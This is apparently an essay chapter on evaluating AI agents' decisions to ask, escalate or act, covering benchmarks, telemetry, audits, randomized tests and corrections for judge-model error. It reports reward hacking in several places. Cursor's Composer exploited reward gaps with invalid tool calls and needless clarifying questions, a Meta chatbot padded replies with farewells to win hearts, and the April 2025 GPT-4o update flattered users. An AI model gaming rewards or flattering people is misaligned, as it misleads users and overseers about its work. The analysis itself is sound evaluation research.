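These models could do most of the work when they had the facts, but they often failed to get them. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average. Claude Opus 4.6 asked more, but it sometimes recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway, which suggests that noticing a problem and acting on it are separate skills.

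Newer models do much better. On the *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3 and Grok 4.7 scored 76.0. The order of these three is uncertain because the margins of error are above four points. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3. The scores are unlabeled but appear to be the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

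Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 on the same leaderboard, well above the average of its two results in the table, so the testing conditions may have changed. Comparing models within the leaderboard is safer, and the best score there is about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6. The leaderboard has no full-information scores for the newer models, so it doesn't show how much of their remaining failure comes from not asking.

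### Ask-F1

An agent could find nearly every blocker by asking about everything. To discourage this, Elfeki and colleagues combine two measures. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either number is low:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

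Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80 percent, but its precision is 4/50, or 8 percent. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or about 14.5 percent. If it had resolved the same four blockers with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80 percent.

| Model | Database recall | Database precision | Database Ask-F1 | Software recall | Software precision | Software Ask-F1 |
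|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.0% | 61.8% | 62.0% | 35.8% | 27.7% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 38.2% | 56.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 23.0% | 38.0% | 28.7% | 30.8% | 60.6% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15.0% | 25.0% | 18.8% | 25.5% | 69.2% | 35.7% |

On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 but solved the most tasks. It asked 4.7 questions per task, more than any other model, and many were off target. Solving a task usually requires resolving every blocker, so off-target questions lower Ask-F1 without preventing a correct solution.

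Ask-F1 also doesn't account for the harm done by mistakes and interruptions. An agent that asks a single useful question and misses the other four blockers has 100 percent precision and 20 percent recall, so it scores 33 percent, more than twice as much as the agent that asked 50 questions. But if each question takes 10 minutes and each missed blocker wastes 240, the agent that asked 50 questions does less damage. With one missed blocker, it loses 50 × 10 + 240 = 740 minutes, while the other agent loses 10 + 4 × 240 = 970.

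### Paying a model to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. During training, each question that targeted a new blocker earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. If u is the chance that a question is useful, its expected reward is

0.3u − 0.1(1 − u) = 0.4u − 0.1

This is positive when u is above 25 percent. At the end of the task, the model also received a bonus equal to the share of blockers it had found. In a task with four blockers, each one found adds 0.25 to the bonus, so a useful question is worth 0.55 in total. The expected value of asking is then positive when u is above about 15 percent.

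The reward therefore penalizes interruption by the same amount whatever is at stake. Before the bonus, the 25 percent threshold suits a mistake that wastes four times as much time as a question takes. The reward would discourage the question about the old drafts, which has only a 10 percent chance of changing what the agent does, even though asking saves 14 minutes on average. If a mistake wasted only 20 minutes, the reward would encourage asking at a 30 percent chance of error, even though the question would take ten minutes and save only six on average.

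A developer who knew L and c could use them to set the reward. If a useful question earned L − c and a useless one lost c, asking would raise the expected reward exactly when u × L exceeded c, where u is the probability that the question is useful. For the drafts, a useful question would earn 230 and a useless one would lose 10.

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues' *HiL-Bench* (2026), a summary on Scale AI's website, describes training separate models on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, then testing them on 30 new tasks of each kind. Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. Both precision and recall improved, so the models had not simply learned to ask more. They also solved more tasks, although the reward did not depend on solving them.

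The model trained on database tasks also became better at asking during software tasks, and vice versa, though both gains were smaller than on the kind of task used for training. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general ability to recognize uncertainty they cannot resolve.

That is plausible, but the two kinds of task have much in common. Each task has three to five blockers, so there is always something worth asking, and the same simulated person answers. A model could improve in both domains partly by learning to expect blockers. Testing it on tasks without any would show whether it also learned when not to ask.

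### Questions that don't affect the decision

HiL-Bench counts all blockers equally, but some missing facts matter more than others. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with 43 planning problems in which a program can calculate how much each fact affects the best plan.

In one problem, an agent plans rides for two vehicles. The person it can ask knows that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. The first deadline changes the best plan. The researchers call the second a twin because it sounds just as important but doesn't affect the plan.

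One approach is to define the value of a fact as its regret. An agent that doesn't know whether the fact holds can choose the plan whose worst result is least bad, and regret is the loss that could still occur under that plan. If one plan is best either way, regret is zero and the agent has no reason to ask. In a candy-blending problem, for example, the price of glucose syrup changes the profit but not the best blend, so its regret is zero.

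The three models that asked regularly learned 39 to 52 percent of the relevant facts before submitting their first plan, but also 32 to 41 percent of the twins. On 17 of the larger problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per problem and learned only 37 percent of the relevant facts. Across all four models, the first plan was unworkable in 58 to 98 percent of problems when the models had to ask, compared with 5 to 28 percent when they received every fact at the start.

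The researchers also had 19 people play the person with the missing facts. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 percent of the people's replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact needed to correct it. A standard simulated person did this in only 7 percent of replies. The simulated person in HiL-Bench returns the exact answer whenever the agent asks the right question, so agents may get less help from real colleagues than they got when they were scored.

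### When acting and asking are both defensible

Each blocker in HiL-Bench must have a single, unambiguous resolution. This makes the scoring repeatable, but many real escalations have no such resolution. Someone can define what counts as a "quick" pit stop, for example, but there is no predefined answer to whether a second complaint about a late delivery should go to the manager.

DelegationBench comes closer to this kind of case. It has 156 short scenarios in which an agent can act, ask for permission, request missing information or refuse. Three computer science students labelled every scenario. They all agreed on 79, split two to one on 70 and had no majority on seven. Pochampally therefore treats the labels as a reference point, not ground truth.

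Agreement with the majority was a poor measure of judgment. A simple rule that only checked for certain words matched the majority label 69.1 percent of the time, more often than eight of ten models did, though the rule was written after the researchers had seen the scenarios.

The benchmark's 48 matched pairs are more informative. The cases in each pair are meant to differ in one feature, such as whether the agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. An evaluator may not know whether the agent should ask in either case, but can expect it to be less willing to act when the action is irreversible. The word rule changed its decision in only nine of the 48 pairs (19 percent), while the models responded in the expected direction in 46 to 71 percent of the 48.

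Matched pairs test whether an agent notices what matters, but not whether it sets the right threshold for asking. An agent could respond to every change and still ask far too often. The pairs are also hard to write. A review found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also changed something else.

A model's behavior may also differ from its stated judgment. All ten models asked less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5 percent of its judgments but ended only 4.2 percent of its tool-based runs with a question. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action, so the cause is unclear. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent will ask should still test it while it carries out tasks.

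Evaluators can also score contested cases by comparing the time escalation is expected to save with the time it takes. Suppose experts estimate a 2 to 20 percent chance that answering the customer directly will go wrong. If a mistake wastes 240 minutes, and escalating would prevent it but take 10 minutes of a manager's time, the expected saving is 4.8 to 48 minutes before subtracting the manager's 10. Some experts would reasonably escalate and others would reasonably answer, so the evaluator should accept both. If every estimate were above 10 percent, the expected saving would be more than 24 minutes, and an agent that failed to escalate would lose more than 14 minutes on average by any expert's estimate.

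## What records of real use can show

The experts who disagreed about the repeat complaint had to guess how often a direct answer goes wrong. A company whose agent already answers customers could check its telemetry, the records of real use that its software produces anyway. These records take little extra effort to collect, and they come from real customers and managers. But they show only what those people did, so an evaluator has to infer what their actions imply about the agent's judgment.

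### What each signal may mean

| Signal | Obvious reading | Other possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves an action | They checked it and agreed | They clicked without reading |
| A person interrupts the agent | The agent was making a mistake | They changed their mind, or wanted to do the next step themselves |
| The agent asks a question | It needed the answer | It could have found the answer in its files |
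| A person keeps the agent's edit | The work was good | Nobody has looked at it since |
| A customer complains | The agent treated them badly | They dislike a policy that the agent applied correctly |
| Nobody complains | Nothing went wrong | The person affected doesn't know what happened |
| The agent hands a case to a person | The case was too hard for it | It passed on an easy case |

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, uses two of these signals to compare versions of its software. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code changes that are still in the user's code after a fixed time. Cursor also uses a language model to read the user's next message. It takes a move to another feature as a strong sign that the agent did its job, and a pasted error report as a reliable sign that it didn't.

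These readings suit code better than office messages because bad code often fails when someone runs it. Nobody can take back a sent email, so every one counts as kept, including one that offended the recipient. An employer could still measure how much of the agent's draft people change before sending it.

People also say little about work they like. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) analyses conversations between a company's senior software engineers and a coding assistant. A judge model labelled 76.6 percent of the engineers' replies after the opening request as neutral, 20.0 percent as negative and 3.5 percent as positive. The judge was highly confident in 81.8 percent of its negative labels but only 18.7 percent of its neutral ones, so rejections are much easier to interpret than neutral replies. But users sometimes rejected work that had followed their instructions, so the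 judge separately recorded whether their criticism was reasonable.

### Approval as a label

Many agents already ask users for approval, so approvals seem like a convenient label for good judgment. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before each action, such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval.

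Most of the prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so a high approval rate makes sense. Users may also reject a good plan because they want to change a single step. But the difference in approval rates suggests that people read plans more carefully than permission prompts, so their approval of a plan is better evidence that they agree with it.

Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a bad command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more prompts.

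Such an approval is only weak evidence that a command is safe, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous, and that people refuse 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones and 3 percent of the safe ones. They then approve about 8.6 dangerous commands and 960 safe ones. About 0.9 percent of the approved commands are therefore dangerous, compared with 1 percent of all commands.

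The experiment was staged, which could have affected the result in either direction. The testers had less to lose from a bad command because they were not working on their own projects, but knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why an automated check would replace most of these prompts by default. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) asks for independent confirmation of the report's separate security claims but accepts that people tire of constant prompts. The exact figure may not apply to ordinary work, but an evaluator shouldn't treat a click on a routine prompt as a considered judgment.

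### Two agents with the same handover rate

Handovers are harder to interpret than approvals, because a good agent and a bad one can hand over the same number of cases. Suppose two customer support agents each receive 1,000 cases, of which 100 are hard enough to need a manager. If each agent hands over 100 cases, both have a handover rate of 10 percent, whether or not those are the hard ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
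|---|---|---|
| Hard cases handed over | 90 | 10 |
| Easy cases handed over | 10 | 90 |
| Hard cases kept | 10 | 90 |
| Easy cases kept | 890 | 810 |

The manager receives 100 cases from each agent. If each hard case that an agent keeps wastes four hours, agent A's mistakes waste 40 hours and agent B's waste 360.

Including the outcomes of handed-over cases could make the comparison worse. Suppose the manager satisfies 70 percent of customers with hard cases and 95 percent of those with easy ones. Agent A's handovers then end well 72.5 percent of the time and agent B's 92.5 percent of the time, so agent B would rank first in a report on handovers.

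A manager who read the handed-over cases would soon notice that most of agent B's were easy. But reading them would not reveal the problem with a third agent, C, which works for a company where 300 of every 1,000 cases are hard. Agent C hands over 90 hard cases and 10 easy ones, the same as agent A, but keeps the other 210 hard cases.

### The missing half of the data

Records of real use reveal unnecessary questions more readily than questions an agent should have asked but didn't. If an agent asks its manager something it could have looked up, the question is in the record and the manager can object to it. But if the agent deletes the old drafts in a client folder without asking, the record shows a completed task. Someone may look for the drafts months later and not connect the loss with the agent, or nobody may ever look for them.

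An evaluator can therefore use telemetry to estimate what share of an agent's questions were useful (precision), but usually not what share of the necessary questions it asked (recall). HiL-Bench could calculate recall only because its researchers had planted the gaps the agent needed to ask about.

Precision can also mislead an evaluator who judges each question by its answer. Under the cost rule for asking, the agent should ask about the drafts even if there is only a 10 percent chance the manager wants to keep them. The manager will then answer "yes, delete them" nine times out of ten. An evaluator who counted those nine questions as needless would penalize the agent for following the rule.

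Suggestions that a model withholds leave no record either. Cursor announced in September 2025 that a new version of Tab, its code completion model, made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If both changes are relative to the old version and people had the same amount of work to do, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The new model therefore seems to have interrupted people less while giving them about as many suggestions they accepted. The figures can't show whether it withheld suggestions that would have prevented a serious mistake.

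### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. This suggests that the agent has some ability to recognize when it is uncertain.

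Anthropic cautions against drawing further conclusions from this pattern. Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect how often it asks. An agent that asked questions at random, but more often during long tasks, could produce the same pattern.

Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 percent of its stops. It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13 percent of cases and to get approval before acting in 11 percent. People most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Some of those interruptions probably happened where the agent should have asked a question, so they are partial evidence of the questions it failed to ask, limited to cases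 where someone was watching closely enough to step in.

Other interruptions had little to do with the agent's judgment. In 7 percent of cases, people had received enough help to continue alone; in another 7 percent, they wanted to take the next step themselves; and in 5 percent, they changed the requirements. An evaluator who counted every interruption as a mistake would penalize the agent for all of these.

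Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. The difference may reflect how they supervise the agent rather than worse performance. New users let it run without approving each action in roughly 20 percent of sessions, but by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Without those approvals, users have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad step they could otherwise have refused beforehand.

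Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent actively. The news site The Decoder described the same figures as showing that these users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, because an interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes people let pass. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

A count of interventions is more useful alongside a measure of results. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. If success had fallen, the same drop in interventions would have suggested that people had stopped paying attention. However, Claude itself judged which tasks succeeded, how complex they were, and why people stopped the agent. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers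 could not read the sessions to check these judgments. Most of the work was also software engineering.

### Auditing the silent cases

An evaluator can find some of the cases where the agent should have asked or escalated but didn't by having people review a random sample of cases in which it did neither. The reviewers should see what the agent could have known at the time but not how the case ended, because knowing that a customer ended up angry makes the earlier decision look worse than it was.

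If reviewers read 100 of the 900 cases that agent B kept, they should find about ten hard ones. That gives an estimate of 90 hard cases among the 900, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 50 to 160. The estimate is imprecise but enough to show that something is wrong. Reviewers who sampled 100 of agent A's cases would find none of its ten mistakes nearly a third of the time.

Reviewers can find more mistakes by concentrating on risky cases. Suppose 100 of agent B's 900 cases are repeat complaints. The reviewers read 50 of these and 50 of the other 800, and find 20 hard cases in the first group and three in the second. Each repeat complaint they read represents two cases and each of the others represents 16, so they estimate 20 × 2 + 3 × 16 = 88 hard cases in total. The estimate depends heavily on the three hard cases in the second group, because finding one more there would raise it by 16.

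Measuring rare harms takes far more cases than people can read. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, whether or not users had rated them. One of the several risks they looked for was that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs. That risk was severe in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, so a sample of 100 would usually contain no severe cases. But the classifier sometimes made mistakes, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as precise estimates.

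A careful audit also doesn't settle what the agent should have done. Reviewers may disagree about a repeat complaint, as any panel of experts may. And they can judge a decision only from the record, so they won't know if a customer threatened to cancel in a phone call nobody logged.

### Randomized tests

A randomized test measures the effects of an agent's decisions, whereas an audit shows which decisions reviewers dislike. A company could randomly assign customers to two versions of an agent, one of which escalates more readily, and compare the share of each group that leaves within three months. The comparison includes every customer, even those whose cases the agent handled itself, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a missed escalation. The test shows the average effect, but not what would have happened to a particular customer under the other version.

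The company could also use randomization to measure how much more often direct answers to repeat complaints go wrong than escalations do, a number the experts had to guess. If the experts accept both options, the company can choose between them at random and compare the results after enough cases. It shouldn't do this where one choice is clearly unacceptable, such as revealing Dana's medical leave.

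Small effects take many cases to detect. If escalation reduces the share of customers who leave from 6 to 5 percent, the company would need about 8,000 customers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The groups can also affect each other. If the version that escalates readily fills the manager's queue, customers in the other group wait longer too, so comparing the groups understates the harm.

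Companies already use randomized tests to decide what to release. Heule and Katz report that using a more expensive model to summarize earlier parts of a conversation made a negligible difference to the quality of Cursor's agent, so the company dropped the idea. But these tests can only compare outcomes that someone chose to record. If a company counts the customers who leave but not breaches of confidence, an agent that customers like could win even if it reveals confidential information.

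### Training on users' reactions

Cursor also uses its users' reactions to train its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, and benchmarks the new version before releasing it. In a randomized comparison with users, the measure of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

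Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the records. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, a badly formed request to read a file or run a command. Discarded examples could not lower Composer's reward, so training made invalid calls more likely on tasks where Composer would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

A less obvious way for Composer to avoid penalties was to ask clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. In a simplified example, an edit earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns nothing. An edit with a 30 percent chance of being kept has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so asking scores better even if the question is useless. The rule for asking would prevent this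 by counting the user's time against the question.

Because of a quirk that Jackson and colleagues don't specify, Cursor's real reward never reversed the incentive to ask questions. The rate of editing fell sharply as a result, and the company changed the reward after noticing the decline. Someone who saw only the rise in questions might have concluded that Composer had become more careful.

Emoji reactions can cause similar problems. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that users gave Meta's AI chatbot. Only about 0.1 percent of messages received one, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict which responses would. They combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions in a randomized test with real users.

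| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. But people often used a heart to end a pleasant conversation, and when the researchers optimized the chatbot too strongly for the score, it began adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also sometimes penalized valid refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Both of the weights given to hearts lowered the safety score, and the greater weight lowered the helpfulness score further. At work, a similar reward could penalize an agent for correctly refusing to share a colleague's private information.

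Reactions from users who can recognize a fault may work much better. *The Verification Horizon* reports that a model scored 59.8 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified after training that made approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Ordinary training on the same conversations produced a score of 54.2 percent. Tests of the code determined these scores, so the model had learned more than how to please the engineers. On tasks the model failed to solve, a judge model also rated its communication 26.5 percent higher.

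The responses that users rejected were still useful for training. In a separate comparison, ignoring them during training lowered the average score on three coding benchmarks from 41.8 to 37.2 percent, while giving them slightly less weight raised it to 44.4 percent. A user may reject a long piece of work because of one error, and the rest can still be worth learning from.

Evaluators can also combine users' rare reactions with evidence from the rest of the record. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a model to predict both user feedback and 24 features of how the agent and the user behaved. On coding tasks where the choice could make a difference, using the model to choose among eight attempts improved results by 15.9 points over choosing at random. Coding tests confirmed that improvement, but no such test exists for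 whether a refusal was tactful.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings and a randomized test can miss the same fault, as happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after completing the release.

The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes together probably weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The preference for agreement seen in laboratory experiments may have played a part, but OpenAI made other changes too, including to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so nobody can say how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

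Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in a randomized test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly identify flattery. OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery that could block a release. It chose the users' reactions over the experts' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

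The Decoder, summarizing an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that the new version won the test because users returned more often. A person might return because the model helped them or because it agreed with them, and the return rate does not distinguish between these reasons. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

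OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over qualitative concerns, even when randomized tests look good. This gives a few testers a lot of influence, and they will sometimes object to a harmless change in style. Their concerns are still a sensible reason to pause and investigate, because testers can notice a fault that nobody has written a measure for. The testers could have compared how the old and new models responded to a bad business plan, for example, so that others could check their concern.

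### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on real use gives a model more opportunities to exploit the reward, but they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulated test, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and object when it doesn't work, so each failed shortcut becomes a bug report that the company can use to improve its training.

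This argument is good when the fault soon hurts the person giving feedback. A programmer whose code crashes has good reason to complain. But Cursor found the excess of clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and Jackson and colleagues do not say that users' complaints helped. Their argument also assumes, as they say themselves, that the reward truly captures what users want.

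Sharma and colleagues compared the share of positive ratings for different kinds of harm in a sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions. These ratings allow a partial test of the argument.

| Evidence in the conversation | Positive ratings compared with the average |
|---|---|
| The AI could lead the user to false beliefs | Higher |
| The user seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of the AI | Higher |
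| The user had acted on the AI's advice or wording against their own values | Substantially lower |

People in the last group had often sent a message the AI drafted and then regretted sending it. The pattern is consistent with users penalizing harm they notice and rewarding some harm they don't. People who adopted a conspiracy theory with the AI's encouragement mostly kept believing it, so they had no reason to complain.

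However, this comparison has limits. The researchers often identified the last group by the user's expressions of regret, so low ratings were likely. Users rated whole conversations, nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious response, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which responses are better. Using it to select among 32 responses did not substantially change the share that encouraged unhealthy reliance on the AI. High user ratings therefore don't always carry over into a trained reward, although this reward didn't substantially discourage the problem either.

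The GPT-4o episode partly supports Cursor, since the flattery became obvious within days of the model's release to everyone. But the flattery was extreme, and OpenAI was already looking at early usage and internal signals as well as user feedback. Milder flattery might have lasted much longer. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the *New York Times* investigation, describes emails that looked like praise but were a warning. OpenAI's leaders received them in March, before the update, from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

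At work, the person harmed is often not the user. Dana, for example, cannot rate the agent's conversations about her because she is not part of them, and collecting more ratings from the coworkers who ask about her would still leave out her view. The employer would have to check a sample of the agent's messages, including some from conversations that the participants enjoyed, against what Dana had agreed to share.

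## Estimating errors and combining the four methods

The four methods can disagree about a decision, or all miss the same mistake. Suppose a customer making a third complaint angrily demands a refund on a wobbly $180 office chair, three days after the return period ended. The AI agent may make exceptions of up to $200 and must escalate "serious complaints", a term its instructions don't define. It politely refuses, quotes the return policy and does not escalate the complaint. Suppose also that nearly every experienced support manager would have wanted to hear about this customer.

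A rubric might check whether the reply states the policy correctly, stays polite, promises nothing unauthorized and escalates any threat of legal action. The refusal passes all four checks because the rubric's author didn't anticipate a third complaint. Raters on the panel will probably prefer this refusal to a ruder one but prefer a refund to either, so their verdict depends on which reply it is compared with. A simulated customer may object once and then accept the policy with thanks. The real customer stops writing and the telemetry records the case as resolved, but a disputed card payment appears in the finance department's records six weeks later.

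| Method | What it sees | Whose standard it applies | Cost | Likely error here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Whatever the checks mention | The author's | Expert time to write it, then very little per run | Too lenient, because no check covers a third complaint |
| Panel | The replies, and any context the raters receive | The raters' | The most per case, especially with experts | Either direction, depending on the raters and the other reply |
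| Simulation | The whole exchange, with an invented customer | The scenario writer's | Building the scenario, then running several models | Too lenient, because the customer gives up easily |
| Telemetry | What people did next, if a system recorded it | The users', as the evaluator interprets their actions | Little to collect, more to audit | Too lenient, because silence looks like success |

The methods differ greatly in cost. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive judge models each give about 5,000 verdicts on individual criteria. By their figures, the total cost was about $1.80 for the cheapest model and about $20 for the most expensive. The texts were short, so grading a full workday would cost more, but in GDPval an expert's time to grade a single task was worth about $86.

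Three of the four methods would probably give this agent too high a score, so averaging the four scores wouldn't cancel the error. The evaluator needs to know how often each method is wrong.

### Correcting a cheap judge

Suppose a judge model passes 70 percent of an agent's 1,000 refund cases. To measure the judge's errors, an expert reviews a separate set of the agent's cases, without seeing the judge's verdicts, until they have labeled 100 runs good and 100 bad. The judge passes 95 of the good runs, so its sensitivity is 95 percent. It fails 80 of the bad ones, so its specificity is 80 percent.

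The judge's passes consist of good runs it recognized and bad runs it missed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these numbers, the estimate is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.75, or 66.7 percent. That means about 667 of the 1,000 runs are good, and the judge passes 633 of them, along with 67 of the 333 bad ones.

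The formula comes from medicine, where *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models and points out that an uncorrected score can be too high or too low. The judge in this example overrates agents whose true rate is below 80 percent and underrates those above it. Two agents with true rates of 50 and 90 percent would score 57.5 and 87.5 percent, so the judge would shrink a 40-point difference to 30 points.

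Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Here it is about 60 to 74 percent. Having the judge grade more runs would narrow the interval only a little. Even if the judge graded unlimited runs, the interval would be about 11 points wide, because the expert reviewed only 200.

If the expert had instead reviewed 200 random cases and ignored the judge, the interval would have been about 13 points, almost the same as the corrected score's. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the human labels directly. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. For a single agent, then, a cheap judge may add little to a small expert review. It saves more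 if the same reviews can be used for many agents, but reusing them is risky.

### When the error rates change

The correction holds only while the judge's error rates stay the same. If a developer trains the agent on this judge's verdicts, the agent may learn to write refusals that sound considerate enough to pass, which would lower the judge's specificity. If specificity falls to 60 percent, the same observed rate of 70 percent implies a true rate of 0.30 / 0.55, or 54.5 percent.

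The score can also rise while performance declines. If the observed rate rises to 75 percent after training, the old correction gives 73.3 percent, an apparent gain of nearly seven points, but the new one gives 63.6 percent, a loss of three. Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a weak judge suggest that training can plausibly have this effect. The expert has to review runs by the trained agent because the old runs don't contain the tricks it learned in training.

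A judge's error rates can also differ between two models that never trained on it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions that had an answer key. By that key, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

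The correction made the result worse because the judge was much better at grading Qwen than Gemma. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. A small divisor magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Measuring those rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A different correction, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the divisor for each model and making weaker claims when it is small or differs between models.

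These corrections all treat the human label as correct. That works for a biology question, but in the refund case, 66.7 percent is only an estimate of the share of runs this particular expert would pass.

### Estimating errors from agreement

If no judge is reliable enough to be the standard, an evaluator can try to estimate every judge's error rate at once. Walter and Irwig, writing about medical measurement, warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always right, because this biases the error rates estimated for everyone else. For example, a student who correctly disagrees with the clinician would be marked wrong.

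In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimate raters' error rates without knowing any true answers. Their data are anaesthetists' ratings of the health of 45 patients before surgery, which Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) use as an example in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. A program can start by treating the majority verdict on each case as correct and estimating each rater's error rates against it. It then recalculates how likely each possible answer is, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate, and uses the result to update the error rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

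A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose three judges make independent errors, and each is equally accurate on good and bad runs. Two judges with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

If judges A and B agree on 86 percent of runs, A and C on 68 percent, and B and C on 66 percent, the left side is 0.72, 0.36 and 0.32. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.81 for judge A, so A is right 95 percent of the time. The same steps give 90 percent for B and 70 percent for C. (Accuracies of 5, 10 and 30 percent would fit equally well, so the evaluator also has to assume that the judges do better than chance.)

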